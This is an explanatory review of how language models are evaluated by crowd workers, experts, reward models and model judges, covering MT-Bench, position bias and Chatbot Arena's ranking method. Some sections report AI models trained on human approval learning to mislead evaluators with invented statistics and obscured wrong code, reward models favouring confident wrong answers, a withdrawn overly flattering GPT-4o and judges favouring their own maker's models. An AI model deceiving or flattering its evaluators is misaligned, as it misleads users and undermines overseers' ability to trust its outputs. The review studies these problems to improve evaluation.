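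Votes on Chatbot Arena also show a strong dislike of refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes, in which a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. That study did not adjust for the kinds of prompt that provoke refusals, and refusing on ethical grounds is different from admitting ignorance. Kireyev compared what users did after the same model refused or answered nearly identical risky prompts. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and for the rest it had no clear effect.

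### When one fault counts as several

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people could judge one quality of a text separately from the others. In some pairs, they replaced one text with the same model's answer to a different request. A worker might see a request for a product description, followed by a suitable description and a summary of a news story. The news summary deserves a low mark for relevance, but the swap doesn't make its facts any more likely to be wrong.

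The workers rated the misplaced text lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. (Crowd workers don't always. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers to judge longer texts, and only 24% passed an attention check meant to be easy.) But the workers in this experiment also marked the misplaced texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although they were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find more faults in a text they already dislike.

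*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports similar confusion among people who evaluated a chatbot over several rounds. They often merged separate criteria, and sometimes valued length and apparent effort more than accuracy. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief to be justified. Adding an accuracy question to a preference survey therefore doesn't guarantee a separate measure of accuracy, because people's responses partly reflect how much they liked the chatbot's answer.

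### Changing the tone

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers, giving the models instructions that the crowd workers could not see. One instruction was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Since the instructions could change how many errors the answers really contained, the researchers marked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used those marks as the reference.

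The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The workers missed many errors even in answers generated without any instruction about tone. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60p per pair and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair and had little time to look anything up.

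Making the language simpler or more complex had no comparable effect. Crowd workers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because good answers may sound assertive for good reasons. The cautious instruction sometimes made answers worse as well as less confident. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model said it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, an answer that deserves a low score regardless of tone.

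### The researchers as experts

The researchers' marks are a weak reference, at best expert labels rather than gold-standard ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they could probably recognise an assertive answer without being told which instruction had produced it. They were experts in language models, with no special knowledge of gin or of the products in the descriptions. The paper calls the marks useful but not strictly unbiased. Using a small group is a particular problem when the judgement is subjective. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts can score the same business proposal very differently. Judging factual errors leaves less room for taste.

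The counts are also small. The published percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. If these counts are right, the assertive answers had only two more errors than the ordinary ones, which could easily be chance.

The main finding doesn't depend on exact figures. Crowd workers found factual errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. If they had been equally good at spotting errors in both, the assertive answers would have to contain less than a third as many errors. That seems unlikely, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

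*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how tone affects people's acceptance of an AI's statements, using known errors so that no one had to judge which statements were wrong. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns in which the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. They also tried hedges based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, which were right only 69% of the time. Acceptance of correct turns that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences in this second test were not statistically significant, but they suggest that people follow the tone whether or not it matches the truth, so hedging helps them catch errors only if the model can identify its errors.

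Models that learn from human preferences can acquire the same bias. A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer, and developers use it to train other models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly over those stated with uncertainty. When correct answers expressed uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

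### Training for approval

The 2024 experiment tested what happens when a model trains on this kind of approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a set of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

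- **Reading questions from QuALITY.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had already settled which answer was correct.
- **Programming problems from APPS.** The model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model by Meta, with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest tests. They used this as a stand-in for human approval because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. Passing the two easiest tests correlated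 more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and paid them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them good reason to try. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. No evaluator in either group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

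| Change after RLHF | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| True accuracy | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

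The last row covers the same questions before and after training, all of which the model got wrong both times. With the reward model based on judgements of arguments, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before it. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. But the model had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument about open-access journals included made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed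 all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written.

### A flaw in the training

The reading models' training had a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen and colleagues' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that it cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. This left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all.

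The language model therefore usually could not find the correct answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. The easiest way to earn more reward was to argue more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models each learned to choose one option almost every time, either A or B.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. With a reward model based on general human preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, Llama 3.1's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as its reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered.

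Wen argues that people in a hurry can't read long passages either, and that judges in an earlier study did not see the whole story. ICLR Blogposts notes that those judges had other help, and that the 2024 paper never mentioned the missing text. The programming task was less affected, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

This greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about evaluators much less, because they did have the full passage. Regardless of how the arguments were produced, people with a financial incentive to be right accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether Llama 3.1's remaining errors would have fooled people as often.

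The time limit matters more for the human result. The evaluators had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words and takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The experiment therefore measured hurried judgement, though votes on a public website are often hurried too.

There is other evidence that training on approval can encourage misleading text. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of answers got the top rating after RLHF, a large rise. At the same time, the answers contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for users' feedback has made real products misleading. (OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.)

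### Errors that are easy to see

Citations make an answer look reliable, but checking one means opening the source. *Search Arena* (2025) studied votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. In its statistical model, citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's score by 0.29, and irrelevant citations raised it by 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded answers for having citations without checking many of them.

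Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred answers whose citations supported their claims. These voters may have known the subject better or cared more about sources, but the two sites' questions also differ.

People also notice some citation errors without opening the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, which anyone can spot by scrolling to the bottom of the answer. These results probably differ largely because some errors take more work to find than others.

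### More time, tools or training

Evaluators could do better in better conditions. Hosking's crowd workers earned 60p per pair, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid annotators. Wen's readers had three minutes. Neither experiment varied the time limit, so we can't tell from them how much extra time alone would help.

Tools can make checking quicker. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers about documents, and 70% of the answers were correct. People with only the full document took longer than people who also had a few relevant passages or help from a language model. Those with the passages accepted the fewest answers, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate, since most of the answers were correct.

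Legal work provides better evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked legal requirements with and without an AI assistant. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement. Those who used it caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost by trusting it too much.

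Help from an AI is less useful when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, where evaluators most need help, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

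Expertise helps, as it did with the machine translations, but experts still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often gave a planted error a lower agreement score without changing their own rating of the video.

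A cheaper option is to have people go through a checklist of specific errors before they give an overall score, as WMT now does. When Hosking and colleagues tried this, people's overall scores matched the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who had not seen the checklist. But a checklist can only make people give more weight to the errors they find, and the crowd workers who found factual errors in just 2.2% of the assertive answers were already using one.

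## MT-Bench: order of presentation and agreement with expert votes

Evaluators often use a model instead of people to compare responses. They usually justify this by saying that a good model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) supplied the evidence in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by testing GPT-4, then the strongest model available. The claim is roughly true of their data, but it is a weaker argument for using model judges than it sounds.

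### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as a chatbot.

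GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then judged pairs of answers. The people saw two answers from unnamed models and chose the better one or called a tie. For some maths and reasoning questions, they could also look at a reference solution. Each person judged at least 20 questions and was paid about $35 an hour, and together they cast around 3,000 votes.

The study counts these people as experts because graduate students are more skilled than average crowd workers. But each got a random selection of questions, so a computer scientist might have had to judge an essay on economics. The researchers also cast some votes themselves, which later let them compare their votes with the recruits' votes. Nobody marked the answers against stated criteria, so the votes are preferences, not gold-standard labels.

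When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed them GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. People said it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better. That may be right, but people also accept fluent arguments for wrong answers, as Wen's evaluators did, and reading GPT-4's reasoning may have biased some of the later votes towards its judgments.

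### Agreement with and without ties

| Agreement rate | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

People who cite the study usually quote the right-hand column, which excludes ties. Those figures are higher partly because chance agreement is more likely with two options than with three. But even after a correction for chance like the one in kappa, excluding ties raises GPT-4's first-turn score from 0.49 to 0.70.

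The rest of the rise comes from discarding the hardest comparisons. On the first turn, leaving out ties cuts the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person from 1,343 to 859. In the other 484, at least one of the two had called a tie. The published percentages imply that both had done so in only about a third of these, so most of the discarded comparisons were disagreements.

GPT-4's ties also include every pair on which its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Leaving out ties therefore hides a judge's inconsistency and inflates the agreement rates of weak judges most. Zheng and colleagues also tested their judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 64% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 54%. Without ties, the rates were 87% and 83%, which narrowed the gap from 10 points to 4, but they covered only nearly two-thirds of the comparisons for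 GPT-4 and about half for GPT-3.5.

The number of ties depends on what people are asked. In MT-Bench, people were instructed to use the tie button sparingly. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People called a tie in 13.8% of pairs when judging overall quality and in 72.4% when judging which answer was more truthful.

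### Does 85% beat 81%?

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but Zheng and colleagues explain why this doesn't show that it was the better judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A model that picks A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will score higher than a typical pair of people, even if it is no more perceptive than they are.

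A fairer measure is how often individual voters matched the majority vote. With ties excluded, they did so 90% to 91% of the time, partly because their own votes counted towards the majority. No judge could have agreed with these voters more often than that, and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time.

The average also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and MT-Bench had plenty of unequal pairs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested three much newer judges on 27,734 pairs of answers from existing collections of human votes, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human votes 68% to 71% of the time. They agreed with each other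 about 82% of the time, so they probably share some preferences that people don't.

The effect of such preferences on a ranking depends on which models they favour. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 favoured its own by about 25%. The researchers thought they had too little data to call this self-preference. Later studies found similar patterns. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in ten Indian languages, found that GPT-4 ranked 1.4 places higher on average when it was the judge, the largest gain among 11 models. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose answers by OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. When such a judge ranks its own maker's models, this pattern is a greater concern than the difference between 81% and 85%.

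### The swap test

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three model judges in both orders. A judge that responds only to the content should give the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
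|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

In one example from the study, GPT-4 compared two guides to business etiquette in Japan and described whichever came first as more detailed.

These pairs were deliberately difficult. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Position bias matters most when two answers are nearly equal. GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on maths and coding questions to 42% on writing questions and 36% on humanities questions.

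Randomness in the model's output explains only part of the flips. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave nine model judges the same MT-Bench comparisons several times in the same order, and on average 89% to 97% of the repeats matched the judge's usual verdict. When they reversed the order of the answers, only 57% to 82% of verdicts held. Repeating a comparison in the same order therefore won't reveal the effect of order.

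Telling the judge to ignore the order doesn't reliably remove position bias either. MT-Bench's standard prompt already included that instruction. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey tested eight models that together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. With one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second answer by five percentage points.

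Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies. The cautious one is to run every comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and count anything else as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. The other is to choose the order at random for each comparison, which requires only one judgment per comparison.

### A judge that always picks the second answer

Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts, and the judge always picks the second answer without reading either. A wins all 100 comparisons if its answer always comes second and loses all 100 if it always comes first, and adding more prompts with the same ordering wouldn't correct this bias.

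If the evaluator tosses a coin to decide the order for each prompt, A wins about 50 times. This turns the bias into noise, with a standard error of five percentage points, so neither model gets an unfair advantage. But the evaluator may conclude that A and B are equally good, even though the judge has not compared them. In the swap test, the judge picks A in one order and B in the other on all 100 prompts, so the evaluator can see that the judge is useless.

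Real judges are only partly like this. Suppose a second judge picks without reading the answers on 40 of 100 prompts. On the other 60, it reads both answers and prefers A's 36 times and B's 24 times.

| | Wins for A, first judge | Wins for A, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| A always shown second | 100 | 76 |
| A always shown first | 0 | 36 |
| Random order | about 50 | about 56 |
| Both orders, win only if the verdict holds | 0 (and 100 ties) | 36 (and 24 losses, 40 ties) |

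A wins 36 of the 60 prompts that the second judge reads, or 60%. Random order lowers A's win rate across all 100 prompts to 56%, because random errors pull it toward 50%, but A stays ahead. The swap test recovers the 36 to 24 result and identifies the 40 prompts on which the verdict depended on the order.

A fixed order also distorts agreement rates. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer that people had chosen came first and 69.3% when it came second, with the same answers and human votes in both cases.

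An evaluator who uses random order can still look for bias by counting how often the second answer wins. With the second judge above, it would win about 70 times out of 100. In the pairs that Wedgwood and colleagues used, it won 53.1% of the time with GPT-5.1, 52.1% with Gemini 3 Flash and 61.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Verdicts that don't depend on order split evenly between the two positions, so an excess of 11.2 points over 50% means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have picked whichever answer came second on at least 22% of the pairs.

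Counting how often a judge picks the first answer misses biases that cancel out. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict without an explanation, on 350 pairs in which one answer was objectively correct. JEV chose the first answer 48.4% of the time, which looks fair. Yet reversing the order changed its verdict on 39 pairs. It chose whichever answer came first on 14 of these pairs and whichever came second on the other 25.

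The direction of the bias also differs between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their twelve model judges tended to favour the first answer, though the effect varied with the language and with the quality being judged. Order now hardly affects the best judges, at least on some kinds of question. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, changed its verdict on only 0.9% of Li's 350 pairs.

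### Are people affected by order?

The human votes that Wedgwood and colleagues used split almost exactly in half between first and second answers. The researchers assigned the positions at random after people had voted, so the votes would have divided evenly whatever order the voters had originally seen. The even split therefore doesn't show that people lack the models' bias.

Measuring whether order affects people's verdicts requires showing them the same pair in both orders, which few studies have done. *PARIKSHA* ran the largest test here, repeating about 2,000 comparisons with the answers reversed. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and so did GPT-4. This suggests that order rarely changes people's verdicts, but many of the pairs were probably easy to judge, since the 30 models ranged from very weak to very strong. GPT-4 was consistent only 65% of the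 time on the near-identical answers in the MT-Bench study, and how consistent people would have been on those is unknown. *PARIKSHA* also used the majority verdict of three people for each pair, which may hide some cases where one person's verdict changed with the order.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with crowd workers on 750 pairs. The workers chose the same position in both orders 20% of the time, compared with 32% for Vicuna, a small open model. Someone picking at random would choose the answer shown first both times in about a quarter of pairs, and the answer shown second both times in another quarter. The 20% could therefore come from careless voting without any preference for a position. Koo and colleagues give only one figure for people, apparently for the position they favoured more, so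 it is hard to tell whether the cause was carelessness or a position preference.

Other evidence is indirect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human preferences, annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. The order wasn't controlled, so stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Position hardly affected Zouhar's translators, who scored several translations on one screen.

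On this evidence, people's position bias is probably small, and smaller than that of most model judges from 2023. But nobody has shown that it is small when the two answers are of similar quality. Zheng and colleagues ran their swap test only on models, so we don't know how much order affected their graduate students' votes. Randomizing the order is an easy precaution with human judges too.

### Agreeing with people and being right

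A judge can give the same verdict when the answers are swapped and still be wrong. GPT-4 was most consistent on maths and coding, yet Zheng and colleagues found that it often marked wrong answers to maths questions as correct. In one question, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One model had answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $295 and marked the second model's answer correct. When the researchers asked it the question directly, it answered $280.

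"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. When it had to solve the problem before judging, it failed in 6 cases, sometimes because it copied a mistake from one of the answers. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and then used its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3.

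In a recent, larger comparison, Li and colleagues tested 17 judges on two benchmarks. RewardBench contains pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning, with one answer in each pair labelled as preferable. JudgeBench contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, with one objectively correct answer in each pair. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the labelled answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

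| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B (a reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |

Apart from one old reward model, every judge scored between 87.5% and 94.3% on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the same 16 judges ranged from 64.0% to 93.1%. Skywork was among the best judges on RewardBench but among the weaker ones on JudgeBench. A good RewardBench score is therefore very weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard question.

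Comparing RewardBench with JudgeBench doesn't cleanly test preference against correctness, because RewardBench's labels come from several kinds of sources and some of its pairs have a right answer, such as code with and without a bug. JudgeBench is also harder. JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored 99% to 100% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the text. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, where the judge has to trace what the code does, JEV scored 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%.

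JEV and GPT-6 Astra tied on RewardBench, so Li and colleagues checked whether scoring against the labels had obscured a difference. A team member reviewed disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The two judges disagreed on 29 of 400 RewardBench pairs, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 17 and JEV on 5. On JudgeBench, the judges disagreed on 69 pairs, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and JEV on 1. GPT-6 Astra was the better judge on both benchmarks.

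## Chatbot Arena: how public votes become a ranking

MT-Bench used 80 fixed questions and a few dozen recruited judges. Largely the same researchers opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It has no fixed questions, and anyone who visits the site can be a judge. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and leading AI companies were citing its leaderboard.

### From a vote to a rank

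Suppose a visitor asks for a packing list for a week's hiking in Norway. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both, although conversations average only 1.3 turns. The visitor then votes for one of the two answers, calls a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name, because those voters may know which model they are judging.

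The site doesn't show all pairs of models equally often. It favours pairs whose win rates are still uncertain, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its standard error:

$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n+1}} ,$$

where *n* is the number of votes the pair already has and $\sigma$ measures how much those votes vary. If $\sigma$ is the same for two pairs, one with 100 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to reach a precision on win rates that took 6,800 votes with random pairing. The saving was much smaller for the models' overall scores (16,400 votes instead of 17,200).

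The vote then goes into a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives each model one score. Without a correction, the pairs that the site shows most often would have the most influence on the scores. The fit therefore weights each vote by the inverse of the probability $P(a_t)$ that the site would show that pair:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(a_t)} \, \log P_s(\text{result of vote } t) .$$

If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. A tie counts as half a win for each model. The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score, is only approximately true. If it explained all the results, every pair would be consistent with the same scores, and the weights would hardly matter.

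Chiang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each score, using a method that remains valid when the statistical model behind the scores is only approximately true. A language model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 1,244–1,256 | 1 |
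| B | 1,245 | 1,238–1,252 | 1 |
| C | 1,236 | 1,231–1,241 | 2 |
| D | 1,228 | 1,222–1,234 | 3 |

Model C comes second even though two models have higher scores, because its interval overlaps with B's. This rule makes it unlikely that any model ranks lower than it should, but a model can easily rank too high. For example, a new model with few votes has a wide interval, so it may share first place partly because there is little evidence about it.

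### Why the founders chose votes

If the questions in a fixed test end up in a model's training data, a high score may only show that the model has seen them before. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so there is no answer key to leak, and they can say which answer they prefer without a shared grading rubric. Free use of many models also gives them a reason to bring real tasks. In slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That claim is more convincing for a packing list than for a tax calculation, where a user may be satisfied with a wrong number.

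The prompts are varied. Chiang and colleagues grouped them by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts. But some topics separate models much better than others. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B in 97% of comparisons on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. The size of one model's lead over another therefore depends on what visitors ask.

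Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and later data fit that expectation. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts were about software or AI. Visitors also repeated some questions, asking 205 times how many r's there are in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles, which probably added mostly noise.

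The mix of topics is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the ranking to choose a model. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The overall ranking could badly mislead someone who wants a model for that kind of work, and more votes from the same visitors wouldn't fix this.

### The 2024 check against experts

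To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had two UC Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judge some of the same battles. Each battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The published win rates are consistent with a sample of 160 battles for each pair of models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They were told to check facts with a search engine, and they took three to five minutes per battle.

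| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, the two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They think the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no correct answer. Voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the two experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

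The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. If we assume that every battle had a winner, someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with the experts in about 83% to 89% of battles, more often than the real voters did. On the same assumption, kappa between voters and an expert ranges from about −0.1 to 0.4. Kappa between the two experts is about 0.5 for the Llama battles and 0.2 for the GPT-3.5 battles, so this sample was a poor test of anyone's judgement on individual prompts.

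The check does show that voters can tell a strong model from a much weaker one, since voters and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of Llama 2 13B. But its win rate converts to a lead of about 250 Elo-style points among voters, compared with 330 to 370 among experts. Random mistakes by voters would shrink the lead, and so would a habit of overlooking the weaker model's errors, as crowd workers did with machine translations. It isn't clear from the published figures how much each contributed.

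A sample of 160 battles is also too small to show whether votes put the best models in the right order. With that many battles, evaluators can distinguish a win rate from 50% only if it is at least about eight percentage points away, and leads at the top of a leaderboard are often smaller than that.

Jung and colleagues later ran a larger test, using maths questions from the 2025 votes that had definite answers. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the answers, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these, only one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Voters tended to choose the wrong answer on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so they must often have been responding to something other than correctness.

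### Voters became harder to please

A ranking that pools votes from many months assumes that a vote means the same thing throughout. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this assumption on votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the developer had published a dated, fixed version or because the model's weights were public.

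For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold. A voter forms an impression of each answer's quality, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and has a minimum standard *r*. The vote is "both are bad" if

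$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r ,$$

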